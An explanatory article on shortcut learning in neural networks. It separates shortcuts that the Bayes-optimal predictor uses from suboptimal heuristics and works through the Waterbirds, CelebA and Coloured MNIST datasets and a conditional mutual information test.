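# Telling shortcuts that are optimal on the training data from heuristics that are not

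## Two ways a network comes to rely on the wrong feature

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained neural network to base its predictions on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but may not accompany it elsewhere. Most standard examples come from image classification. If nearly all the cows in a network's training photographs stand on grass, the network may fail to recognise a cow on a beach, because it relies partly on the grass to identify cows. It can still score well on an ordinary test, since the test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs and also show cows on grass.

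Two classifiers can both rely on the background in this way for different reasons. One that identifies animals in everyday photographs may do so because the animals are often half hidden or far away, and the surroundings then provide information that the visible part of the animal doesn't. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives the example of a dog that is nearly impossible to identify without the owners who appear around it. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measured how well networks can classify images from the background alone. Networks trained on images without the object chose the right one of nine classes about 40 to 50% of the time, against 11% for guessing. For about 35% of the test images, networks trained on ordinary images gave the right answer only when the background was suitable. A better network than these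 might get more information from the animal itself, but some photographs show the animal too unclearly to settle what it is, and even an ideal classifier would have to use the surroundings in those cases.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a set of pictures for training classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water or land, with a background that matched the bird 95% of the time. The bird is in every picture and its species determines the label, so a classifier could in principle be right every time by looking only at the bird. One that looked only at the background would be wrong on one picture in twenty, but networks trained in the usual way still rely on the background.

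### Basic terms

The *training distribution* is the source of the training examples. For the composite birds, it is the procedure of pairing birds with backgrounds, which could produce pictures indefinitely. The *sample* is the finite set of examples that a network trains on.

A classifier gives each possible label a probability. Its *cross-entropy* on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. This is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. *Standard training* means minimising the average cross-entropy on the sample by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights in a direction that lowers the average. The *population loss* is the expected cross-entropy over the training distribution, which one can estimate on fresh examples from that distribution.

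The *Bayes-optimal predictor* is the function of the input with the lowest population loss. For cross-entropy, it is the conditional distribution P(y | x), which assigns each label y the frequency with which it occurs with input x. Its loss is zero only where the input determines the label.

The *core feature* is the property meant to decide the label, and its relation to the label stays the same outside the training data. A *shortcut* is a feature that correlates with the label in training, but its relation to the label may change elsewhere. The *majority group* consists of the examples where the shortcut points to the right label (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land), and the *minority group* consists of those where it points to the wrong one. Researchers usually detect reliance on a shortcut by measuring *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut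 value where it is lowest.

### The two cases

A *distribution-optimal shortcut* is one that the Bayes-optimal predictor on the training distribution uses. If the core feature c and the shortcut s together contain everything in the input that bears on the label y, the shortcut is distribution-optimal exactly when P(y | c, s) differs from P(y | c) for some combination of c and s that occurs in training. In other words, the shortcut still gives some information about the label once the core feature is known. The best predictor that ignores s then has a higher population loss than the best predictor that uses both features, so the training objective rewards a network for using the shortcut as the Bayes-optimal predictor does.

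A *suboptimal heuristic* is a learned rule whose population loss on the training distribution is higher than that of an available alternative. The clearest cases are those where the core feature c alone determines the label y. The shortcut s then adds no information about y once c is known, so P(y | c, s) equals P(y | c), and the Bayes-optimal predictor ignores s and has zero loss. For the composite birds, a rule that uses only the background and puts 95% on the matching kind of bird has a population loss of about 0.20 (in natural logarithms), while a rule that identifies the bird correctly can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

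In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) contrast tasks in which the Bayes-optimal predictor depends on both features with tasks that have what they call a perfect stable feature, one that determines the label by itself. The word "available" in the definition of a suboptimal heuristic is ambiguous, because an alternative may exist as a mathematical function but be out of reach for a given network or a given sample. Rules that use different features can also reach the same loss, which then gives no basis for choosing between them.

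One label applies to a feature in a distribution and the other to a rule that a network has learned, so both can apply to a single model. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated data in which the Bayes-optimal predictor made some use of the shortcut. They varied the shortcut's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) and its *availability* (how easily a network can extract it from the input). When the shortcut was available enough, networks relied on it more than the optimal predictor did, even where it was less predictive than the core feature. In such a model, reliance up to the optimal predictor's level is distribution-optimal, and only the excess is a fault of learning.

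### The common explanation and where it stops

Most accounts of shortcut learning say that a network learns a shortcut because it improves prediction in training, and that problems begin when the correlation changes. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, list several rival hypotheses and say the most common is that models rely on spurious features when the core features are only partly predictive or less useful. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) build the same idea into a definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, which studies models that predict which optimisation algorithm will do best on a given problem. They count a feature as spurious if it carries information about the target that the core feature lacks during training, but carries no such information once the model is in use.

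This explains distribution-optimal shortcuts well but gives the wrong answer for the composite birds. The bird determines the label, so the background adds no information and would not be a spurious feature under the definition that Tanaka and colleagues use. Yet networks that rely on the background misclassify waterbirds in forests. A background rule is much more useful than guessing but worse than a rule that uses the bird, so an explanation based on usefulness needs a stated comparison. If the comparison is with the best rule, the explanation doesn't account for why training, which is designed to lower the loss, would end at a rule with a higher loss.

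The two cases were conflated partly for historical reasons. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped failures from vision, language and medicine, and defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on fresh examples from the training distribution but fail on systematically different ones. A rule can meet this definition whether or not a better rule exists for the training distribution, so the definition covers both cases. In one of their examples, a network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token in the image, and using that hospital's rate of pneumonia. If the lungs in the scan leave real doubt about the diagnosis, the hospital's rate is legitimate evidence on the training distribution and any good predictor would use it. If the lungs alone are enough to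 make the diagnosis, the network has learned a worse rule than it could have.

Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to a "Principle of Least Effort", where what counts as easy depends on the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method. Some of these causes can produce a suboptimal heuristic. For example, they observe that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. But they do not distinguish this from the case where the simple predictor is part of the optimum. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a field still split into communities that use different terms and seldom cite one another. They explain shortcuts by simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn features that are easy to fit, but they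 too do not ask whether the easy feature adds information.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, had already noted that existing theory assumed the core feature was either only partly predictive or harder to learn than the shortcut. They argued that neither explanation holds when the core feature is simple and fully predictive, yet networks still fail. Puli and colleagues later recast the point in terms of the Bayes-optimal predictor and proved that standard training of a linear model can still favour the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, have since given a proof for a two-layer network trained on noiseless labels. These proofs establish that suboptimal heuristics occur, at least in simple models.

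### Three recurring datasets

Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds dataset consists of composite pictures that place photographed birds on water or land backgrounds. Seabirds such as gulls and puffins and waterfowl such as mallards are labelled waterbirds, and all other species landbirds. The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In training, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land. After standard training, a ResNet-50 (a widely used image network) reached 97.3% average accuracy on new pictures, weighted to the training proportions, but 60.0% on its worst group. The average is higher than the 95% that the background alone would allow, so the network had learned something about the birds, though it still relied heavily on the background.

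The CelebA hair-colour task uses photographs of celebrities. The label is blond or dark hair, and the shortcut is the person's gender. This correlation was already in the photographs, and nobody chose its strength. Of 162,770 training images, 1,387 (less than 1%) show blond men. The same kind of network reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on its worst group. Puli and colleagues treat both Waterbirds and CelebA as tasks in which the core feature determines the label. The core feature is the bird's body in Waterbirds and the hair in CelebA. This assumption is a little less secure for CelebA, because it holds only to the extent that the recorded labels match the hair visible in the picture.

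*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Coloured MNIST, which is different by design. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, digits 0 to 4 are given one provisional label and digits 5 to 9 the other. A random quarter of these labels are then flipped, so a rule based on the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Each image is then coloured red or green to match the resulting label, except in a fixed share of cases: 20% in one part of the training data, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test data, where the correlation is reversed.

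If the two training parts are equally large, colour matches the label 85% of the time. When colour and shape agree, they are both right about 94% of the time. When they disagree, colour is right about 65% of the time. The Bayes-optimal predictor therefore always predicts the label that colour indicates and uses shape only to adjust its confidence. Its population loss is about 0.35, against 0.42 for the best rule that uses only colour and 0.56 for the best that uses only shape. Colour is a distribution-optimal shortcut here, so better training would not stop a network from using it. In the original experiment, standard training produced 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. The 87.4% is higher than the 85% that any predictor could expect on new images from the training distribution, which suggests that the network had also memorised some of the flipped labels in its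 sample.

### Why the distinction matters in practice

A network trained on Waterbirds and one trained on Coloured MNIST both do well on familiar data and badly once the correlation breaks, and the size of the drop does not show which kind of shortcut is responsible. The two differ in how they respond to better optimisation, meaning a lower population loss, which brings a network closer to the Bayes-optimal predictor. On Coloured MNIST, that predictor uses colour as fully as the data justify, so a network that had underused colour will come to rely on it more. On Waterbirds, the optimal predictor uses the bird, and a network that matched it would not need the background.

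A small experiment by Sreekumar and Boddeti shows the two effects working in opposite directions. They trained simple networks of various sizes on artificial points in the plane and measured how much accuracy fell without the correlation between core feature and shortcut. When the core rule was complicated but learnable, larger networks were more robust. When the classes overlapped, so that the core feature could not determine the label, larger networks were more prone to use the shortcut, especially if few training examples broke the correlation. The direction of these results is what we would expect from the definitions, but network size is only a rough proxy for better optimisation, and toy data cannot establish how large the effect is in realistic models.

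The same distinction matters when choosing between candidate models. On Coloured MNIST, picking the model with the best accuracy on held-out examples from the training distribution favours one that follows colour, because colour predicts the label 85% of the time and digit shape only 75%. When the core feature predicts the label perfectly, the same selection rule favours models that rely on it. Puli and colleagues note that, on such a task, only models that rely on the core feature more than on the shortcut can reach the highest held-out accuracy.

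A network can have a low loss on its training sample while its population loss is still well above the minimum. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds and CelebA classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but did badly on new examples from the rarest groups. They had fitted the few training examples in those groups without learning a rule that generalized to others like them. Running the same training for longer would have had almost no errors left to correct.

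## Choosing the standard against which a shortcut counts as optimal

Once a network has fitted nearly every picture in its Waterbirds sample, no other rule can do much better on that sample, though many could do better on new pictures. Whether its use of the background is a mistake therefore depends on which pictures one uses to measure the loss. The answer can also depend on which functions one compares the network's rule with, whether the objective includes a penalty on the weights, and whether one scores predictions by cross-entropy or by accuracy.

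The Bayes-optimal predictor is a sensible default standard because it does not change with the network or the training method. Other standards are legitimate, but anyone who bases a diagnosis on one should state it, because two people who agree on every measurement of a network can still disagree about whether its shortcut is optimal if they use different standards.

### The distribution or the finite sample

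Suppose someone trains a classifier on only 20 composite bird pictures. There is a 36% chance that all 20 birds appear on their matching backgrounds. In that case, a rule that uses only the background makes no errors on the sample, so no other rule can do better there. The background rule will still be wrong on one in twenty new pictures.

A larger sample will almost certainly include some exceptions, and the question becomes whether there are enough of them to justify a more complicated rule. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat this as a problem of describing the training labels as briefly as possible. One first describes the rule, then whatever is needed to recover the labels from its predictions. Leaving out a term that is the same for every rule, the expected length for N examples is

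L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the length of the description of rule p, and D(p) is the amount by which its population loss exceeds the Bayes-optimal predictor's. The first term is a fixed cost and the second grows with the sample. Say that a rule for recognising the bird takes 1,000 more units to describe than a rule for recognising the background, in the same units as the loss. The background rule costs an extra 0.20 per picture, so it gives the shorter description up to about 5,000 pictures, and the bird rule gives the shorter one after that.

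Marty and colleagues tested the idea on a variant of Coloured MNIST in which each image also carried a small watermark. In one set-up, larger samples moved the networks from colour to digit shape. In another, the watermarks predicted the label better than shape did, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. There, larger samples moved the networks from shape to the watermarks, which are another shortcut. Across the configurations, the sample sizes at which the networks switched had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes that the formula predicted. The researchers derived the description lengths from how quickly networks learned each feature by itself, so the result may reflect speed of learning more than compression.

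By the finite-sample standard, a network that uses colour when data are scarce has made the best of its sample, even if shape is the better predictor and a rule based on it would have lower population loss. We can use the finite-sample standard to judge whether we should have expected more from a learner, and population loss to judge whether a better rule exists.

### Two kinds of suboptimal heuristic

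A suboptimal heuristic is *tied on the sample* if the network reaches about the same training loss as it would with a better rule, by using the shortcut for the majority of examples and memorising the minority. It is *worse on the sample* if the better rule would have reached a lower training loss.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives clear cases of heuristics that roughly match a perfect rule on the training sample. Each input had 50 coordinates. A single threshold on one coordinate predicted the class correctly 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 determined the class completely, but the two classes alternated along it in seven bands, so a rule based on it needed six thresholds. Networks of several sizes reached 98% to 99.9% accuracy on the training examples but only about 95% on new ones. Scrambling all the banded coordinates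 left accuracy on new examples almost unchanged, while scrambling the single-threshold coordinate reduced it to chance. The networks had therefore learned nothing general from the banded coordinates, and their extra training accuracy must have come from memorising particular examples.

This experiment also shows what it means for a better rule to be "available". When Shah and colleagues removed the noisy coordinate, the same kinds of network learned to classify new examples perfectly. These architectures could therefore learn the better rule from the sample, and the networks missed it only when the easier, noisy coordinate was present. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did not fix the problem.

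The proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar gives an example of a heuristic that does worse on the sample than the true rule. Their network receives a fresh batch of examples at every step, so it cannot gain by memorising old ones. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, and the label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two coordinates, which is positive when they differ. A third coordinate, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a small share of examples. Four hidden neurons are enough to compute the label exactly. Yet after roughly as many examples as would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut, the network is right on almost every example where the shortcut matches the label and wrong on almost every example where it doesn't. A network that computed XOR would have had a lower loss on the same training batches.

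The proof assumes that the minority share shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer, so the network loses less and less accuracy by ignoring the minority. LaBonte and Muthukumar present preliminary evidence that, with a constant share, the network eventually learns XOR but also keeps the shortcut. Such a heuristic may therefore be only a stage of training. The simplest way to tell the two kinds apart is to compute the training loss on minority examples separately. The loss is close to zero if the network has memorised them and high if it still gets them wrong.

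### All functions or only those the network can express

A linear classifier cannot compute XOR. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's data, neither of the first two coordinates helps such a classifier, so the best linear rule relies entirely on the shortcut. The shortcut is therefore optimal among linear functions but not among all functions.

A restricted class can favour a shortcut even when it contains a rule that handles the minority well. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study data that fall into clusters, with large clusters for the examples where the shortcut matches the label and small ones for the exceptions. They derive the best linear function under squared error, which is the average squared difference between the output and a label of +1 or −1. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another as seen from the origin, the weight that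 this function puts on the direction of cluster k has the size

|wₖ| = πₖmₖ / (V + πₖmₖ²)

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data, mₖ is the distance of its centre from the origin, and V is the average variance within clusters along any one direction. The sign of the weight is that of the cluster's label. If V is negligible, πₖ cancels and the size of the cluster makes no difference. Otherwise, a larger cluster gets a larger weight when the centres are equally far out.

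Suppose the data form four clusters whose centres are all at distance 1. Two majority clusters, one for each label, contain 45% of the data each, and two minority clusters contain 5% each. If V is 0.05, the weights are 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 for the majority clusters and 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 for the minority clusters. If the clusters are normally distributed, a function with these weights misclassifies about 6% of minority examples and 0.3% of majority examples. Equal weights would misclassify 1.3% of each group, but the overall squared error would be higher. If V is only 0.0005, the weights are 0.999 and 0.990, and the bias towards the majority almost disappears.

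A linear network trained to its exact optimum would still lean this way, so better optimisation would not help. A more flexible function could avoid doing so. For instance, giving each point the label of the nearest cluster centre would misclassify fewer than 0.2% of the examples in every cluster, but no linear function can do this.

Lim and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small nonlinear network, whose decision boundary tilted towards the larger clusters when the clusters were spread out but not when they were tight. That result is harder to interpret because the Bayes-optimal boundary also moves with the clusters' relative sizes when they overlap. Limits on the function class probably matter most for linear classifiers and other small models, since a large network can usually express the better rule.

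### The loss alone or with a penalty

Many training procedures add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, called a ridge penalty in regression. The penalty can make an otherwise useless feature worth using. Suppose the target equals the core feature exactly, and the shortcut has the same variance as the core feature and a correlation of 0.9 with it. Under squared error alone, the best linear rule puts a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the shortcut. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squared weights, the best weights are 0.725 and 0.225. Two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight, and because the features are so similar, splitting the weight between them reduces accuracy only slightly.

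In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse the effect when the data are finite and the labels noisy. They replace an input's core feature with an unrelated one and measure how much the model's output still varies with the original label. When there is enough data to determine a unique solution, ordinary least squares does not rely on the shortcut on average, but adding a ridge penalty introduces such reliance. They also prove that the penalty with the lowest population loss lies in a range where increasing the penalty increases the reliance. Tuning the penalty on held-out data from the training distribution therefore tends to select a model that uses the shortcut to some extent.

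A penalised model that uses the shortcut has a higher population loss than the true rule, which ignores the shortcut. It can still have a lower population loss than the unpenalised model fitted to the same sample, because the penalty reduces how much the model learns from noise. Whether its shortcut is a fault depends on whether we compare it with the true rule or with the unpenalised model.

In the linear networks that Lim and colleagues study, adding a strong squared-output penalty to the cross-entropy loss brings the relative weights close to those that squared error would give. The networks therefore still lean towards majority clusters, even though the penalty discourages large margins.

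### Log-loss or accuracy

Log-loss depends on the probabilities a classifier assigns, while accuracy depends only on whether the most probable label is right. Suppose that two labels are equally common, that the core feature indicates the right one 90% of the time and the shortcut 80%, and that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the core feature is more likely to be right, so adding the shortcut cannot raise accuracy above 90%. It does improve the probabilities, because the label that the core feature indicates has a 97% chance of being right when the shortcut agrees and a 69% chance when it doesn't. The shortcut is therefore part of the optimum for log-loss but adds nothing to accuracy. Log-loss is the relevant measure for explaining what standard training rewards, even if the eventual user cares only about accuracy.

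### When the loss does not choose between features

When rules that use different features have the same population loss, neither is suboptimal, and something other than the objective determines which one a network learns. If two features always coincide in training, nothing in the data indicates which is the core feature and which is the shortcut. More data from the same source will not break a tie in population loss, but enough of it will expose a heuristic that tied only on the training sample.

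Shah and colleagues built ties between features by making the single-threshold coordinate as reliable as the banded ones. Several types of network then used only that coordinate. Scrambling all the banded coordinates, 49 in one version and 249 in a larger one, had no effect on how well the networks ranked new examples. In an image version, each input showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. The digit 0 always came with a car, and the digit 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone. This tie was slightly uneven in practice, since one of the networks reached only 95.4% accuracy from the vehicle alone.

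The preferences are fairly consistent between architectures. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on images of simple objects whose colour, shape, scale and orientation all indicated the label equally well. It then tested them on new combinations, such as the colour of one class with the shape of another. A plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all classified by colour, over ten random initialisations each. When colour was not among the cues, they classified by scale. On photographs of faces, the networks generally relied on ethnicity over gender and gender over age.

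As a rough measure of complexity, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest convolutional network that could fit the labels from each feature alone. It needed about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. Their convolutional network preferred the features in the same order. But the measure comes from networks of the same family, so it is closer to availability than to simplicity independent of the network.

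Language models may also have to choose between rules that fit the training data equally well. In a 2026 test, the small language model Qwen3-1.7B learned to sort passages into two classes. All the code was in Spanish and all the prose was in English, so the model could sort equally well by "code or prose" or by "Spanish or English". Given Spanish prose and English code, the fine-tuned model sorted by language. The experimenters repeated the test with 663 pairs of features, drawn from a list of 37. They estimated a single strength score for each feature, and these scores predicted which feature the model would use in 92% of the pairs held out from the estimation. They did not review their AI-written code in detail, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

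Describing the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it, although both rules still fitted the training labels. Adding a third combination to the training data still left more than one rule that fitted. If English code joins Spanish code in one class, language alone no longer fits, but "code" and "anything except English prose" both do, and they classify Spanish prose differently. Across the 663 pairs, training on three combinations led to the intended answer on the fourth in 69% of cases.

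A penalty can also break a tie between rules with equal loss. Suppose a shortcut and another feature always agree, but the shortcut's values are ten times as large. Without a penalty, the loss is the same however much each feature contributes to the output. A ridge penalty favours a linear rule in which the shortcut supplies about 99% of the output, because larger values need smaller weights.

### The possible verdicts

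| Verdict | What the comparison shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution-optimal shortcut | The Bayes-optimal predictor uses the shortcut | Colour in Coloured MNIST |
| Optimal only by a narrower standard | The rule is the best for a stated function class, penalty or sample size, but not among all functions | A linear function that leans towards majority clusters |
| Suboptimal heuristic, tied on the sample | Higher population loss than an available alternative, but about the same training loss | A 95% reliable coordinate preferred to fully reliable ones |
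| Suboptimal heuristic, worse on the sample | Higher population loss and higher training loss than an available alternative | A linear shortcut preferred to XOR |
| Tie | Rules that use different features have the same population loss | Spanish code and English prose |

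## Testing whether the shortcut adds information about the label

The Bayes-optimal predictor for a set of real photographs is unknown. To find out whether it uses a shortcut, we only need to test whether the shortcut reduces uncertainty about the label once the core feature is known. If it does, the shortcut is distribution-optimal. Otherwise, a network that relies on the shortcut has learned either a suboptimal heuristic or one of several equally good predictors.

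### Conditional mutual information

The conditional entropy H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains about the label Y when the core feature C is known. It equals the lowest expected log-loss that any predictor can reach from C alone. Base-2 logarithms give it in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss, or 0.693 in the natural-logarithm units of the earlier sections.

The *conditional mutual information* between the label and the shortcut S, given the core feature, is

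I(Y; S | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, S)

The conditional mutual information between the shortcut and the label, given the core feature, is the average number of bits by which the shortcut reduces uncertainty about the label once the core feature is known. It is never negative. If the core feature and the shortcut together contain everything in the input that bears on the label, it is positive exactly when the shortcut is distribution-optimal, and it equals the extra population loss of the best predictor that ignores the shortcut.

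The ordinary mutual information I(Y; S) measures how much the shortcut alone reveals about the label. It can be large even when the conditional mutual information is zero, so a strong correlation between shortcut and label doesn't show that the shortcut adds information.

### Three worked cases

In each case below, the two labels are equally common, and the core feature's errors are independent of the shortcut's errors given the label. Let h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) be the uncertainty about a two-way label when one option has probability p.

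Case (a) is Coloured MNIST, where digit shape indicates the label correctly 75% of the time and colour 85%. Shape alone leaves h(0.75) = 0.811 bits. The two features agree on 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 67.5% of images. There they are right with probability 0.6375/0.675 = 94.4%, which leaves 0.3095 bits. They disagree on the other 32.5%, where colour is right with probability 0.2125/0.325 = 65.4%, which leaves 0.9306 bits. The average uncertainty given both features is

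0.675 × 0.3095 + 0.325 × 0.9306 = 0.511 bits

Colour therefore adds 0.811 − 0.511 = 0.30 bits of information about the label per image beyond what shape provides. It also changes decisions, because the best rule always follows colour, which raises accuracy from 75% to 85%.

In case (b), colour is as reliable as before but shape is always right. Shape alone leaves h(1) = 0 bits of uncertainty about the label, so colour can't reduce it further. Colour by itself would still remove 1 − h(0.85) = 0.39 bits, but shape already provides all of that information.

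In case (c), the core feature is right 99% of the time and the shortcut 90%. The core feature alone leaves h(0.99) = 0.0808 bits. The features agree on 89.2% of examples, where they are right with probability 0.891/0.892 = 99.9%, which leaves 0.0126 bits. On the other 10.8%, the core feature is right with probability 0.099/0.108 = 91.7%, which leaves 0.4138 bits. The average is

0.892 × 0.0126 + 0.108 × 0.4138 = 0.0559 bits

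and the shortcut saves about 0.025 bits. As in the earlier example of features that are right 90% and 80% of the time, the shortcut never changes the best decision but does lower the log-loss, here by almost a third.

With independent errors, the optimal predictor adds each feature's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), in favour of the label that the feature indicates. The log-odds are 1.10 for shape and 1.73 for colour in case (a), and 4.60 for the core feature and 2.20 for the shortcut in case (c). The feature with the larger log-odds determines the predicted label, and the other only adjusts the confidence.

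### Noisy labels do not always make a shortcut informative

The result in case (a) depends on how the noise arises, so a shortcut is not always worth using when the core feature is imperfect. In Coloured MNIST, colour is based on the label after the random flips, so it carries information about which labels were flipped.

Suppose instead that colour matched the provisional label, which depends only on the digit, 85% of the time. Shape would still match the final label 75% of the time. Colour would match it in 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 67.5% of images, which is well above chance. But colour would add no information about the final label for someone who already knew the shape, because the label flips would be unrelated to colour.

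| Case | Core feature right | Shortcut right | Bits left by core feature | Bits left by both | Log-loss saved | Accuracy gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Colour matches the flipped label | 75% | 85% | 0.811 | 0.511 | 0.300 | 10 points |
| (a′) Colour matches the provisional label | 75% | 67.5% | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) Shape always right | 100% | 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (c) Shape nearly always right | 99% | 90% | 0.081 | 0.056 | 0.025 | 0 |

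A shortcut is informative if it carries information about the cases where the core feature fails. *Invariant Risk Minimization* describes the same mechanism for linear regression. There, the target is a multiple of the core feature plus noise, and a regression on all the inputs uses the shortcut when the shortcut correlates with that noise.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) prove a related result in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*. They imagine an ideal distribution in which every value of the shortcut is equally common with every label, and define the robust features as the most compact summary of the input that keeps all the information about the label under that distribution. Suppose the training data differ from this ideal only in how often each input appears, so the probability of each label for a given input is the same. If every possible input also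 occurs in training, the robust features are still the most compact sufficient summary on the training distribution, so the optimal predictor does not need the shortcut. If some inputs never occur in training, the optimal summary may contain a shortcut that coincides with the robust features, which is a tie. The theorem does not cover Coloured MNIST, because reversing the colour correlation changes the probability of each label for a given coloured digit.

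Zhou and colleagues use a broader definition of "spurious" than the conditional information test implies. They count a learned feature as spurious if it can vary under the ideal distribution while the robust features stay fixed. In language, they give the example of negation. "Don't worry" and "Be calm" mean much the same, but only the first is negated. Colour is spurious by this definition in all four rows of the table, although of the three rows that involve colour at 75% or 100% shape accuracy, it is worth using in only one.

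### Running the test on real data

For a real dataset, one can estimate the two entropies by training two predictors of the same type on examples from the training distribution, annotated with the label, the core feature and the shortcut. The first predictor gives the probability of the label from the core feature alone, and the second uses both the core feature and the shortcut annotation. The first predictor's average log-loss minus the second's, measured on held-out examples from the same distribution, estimates I(Y; S | C). If both features take only a few values, a table of label frequencies for each combination can replace the trained predictors.

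Accuracy can't replace log-loss here because it would miss the whole gain in case (c). But log-loss also penalizes overconfidence. A core-only predictor that is right 99% of the time but always reports 99.99% confidence has a log-loss of 0.133 bits, rather than the 0.081 it would have if it reported 99%. The second predictor could then appear to save 0.05 bits just by being less overconfident. Recalibrating both predictors on separate data, so that their stated confidence matches how often they are right, removes most of this problem.

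A small gain can go undetected in a small held-out set. In case (c), nearly all the benefit comes from the nine examples in a thousand where the core feature is wrong and the shortcut is right. With 300 held-out examples, the standard error of the estimated gain would be about 0.018 bits, not much less than the gain. As a control, one can shuffle the shortcut annotations among examples with the same core value and repeat the comparison. Any gain that remains must come from the fitting procedure, because the shuffled annotations carry no information about the label beyond what the core feature provides.

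### When the measure of the core feature is poor

The most common false positive arises when the predictor uses a poor stand-in for the core feature. In case (b), shape determines the label, but suppose the experimenter measures shape with a small digit classifier that is right only 95% of the time. The classifier's output leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty about the label, and adding colour reduces this to 0.205. Colour appears to add about 0.08 bits because it compensates for the classifier's mistakes, but it would add nothing if the predictor used the true shape.

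Improving the stand-in reveals the error, because the apparent gain falls to 0.017 bits with a digit classifier that is right 99% of the time and disappears with a perfect one. In case (a), the gain would level off at 0.30 bits, even with a perfect classifier. A good stand-in is easy to make for Coloured MNIST because one can remove the colour. A network that *Invariant Risk Minimization* trained on greyscale versions of the images reached 73.0% accuracy on the test data, close to the 75% that a perfect shape classifier would reach.

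The opposite error is to give the core-only predictor information that the input does not contain. In Waterbirds, the species annotation determines the label by definition, so a test that used it would find that no other feature adds information, even if half the birds were hidden behind reeds. But a network receives only the image, and if the visible part of a bird leaves its species in doubt, the background adds information about the label, as it does for half-hidden animals in everyday photographs. Puli and colleagues define the core feature as a function of the input, so when they call it perfect, they assume that the image determines the label, which is a stronger assumption than that the species determines it.

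A fairer test on Waterbirds would blank out the background, train the strongest available classifier on the bird alone, and check whether adding the background annotation improves its log-loss. The improvement would usually overstate how much the background adds, because even a strong classifier misses some of the information in the bird's pixels. If the improvement keeps shrinking as the classifier gets better, the background is probably redundant.

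A third feature in the input can cause a similar problem. Camera type might appear to add information about a diagnosis only because the hospital that uses one type of camera treats older patients. If the patient's age is also visible in the scan, the optimal predictor can use age directly and does not need camera type. The core-only predictor should therefore include every other legitimate feature in the input.

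### Label noise in CelebA and CivilComments

The CelebA task looks like case (b), because hair colour is supposed to determine the label. If annotators randomly mislabelled 2% of men and 2% of women, whatever their hair colour, gender would still add no information once hair colour is known, as in case (a′). Gender adds information only if the errors depend on gender.

Borderline hair color is the most likely source of such errors. Suppose that a tenth of the pictures show hair between blond and dark, that half of these are of women, and that annotators call the hair blond for 60% of the women and 20% of the men. On those pictures, knowing the person's gender reduces the uncertainty about the label from 0.971 to 0.846 bits. Averaged over the whole dataset, the reduction is about 0.012 bits. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a distribution-optimal predictor would use gender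 in CelebA. It would use gender only when the hair was ambiguous.

CivilComments is a harder case because its labels record people's judgements rather than a visible property like hair colour. The task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity. Puli and colleagues use eight types of identity, which with two labels gives 16 groups. If readers are more likely to call a comment toxic when it mentions a particular group, the mention predicts the recorded label even among comments that are otherwise equally hostile. A network that reproduced this pattern would be following the training distribution correctly, and the fault would lie in the labels.

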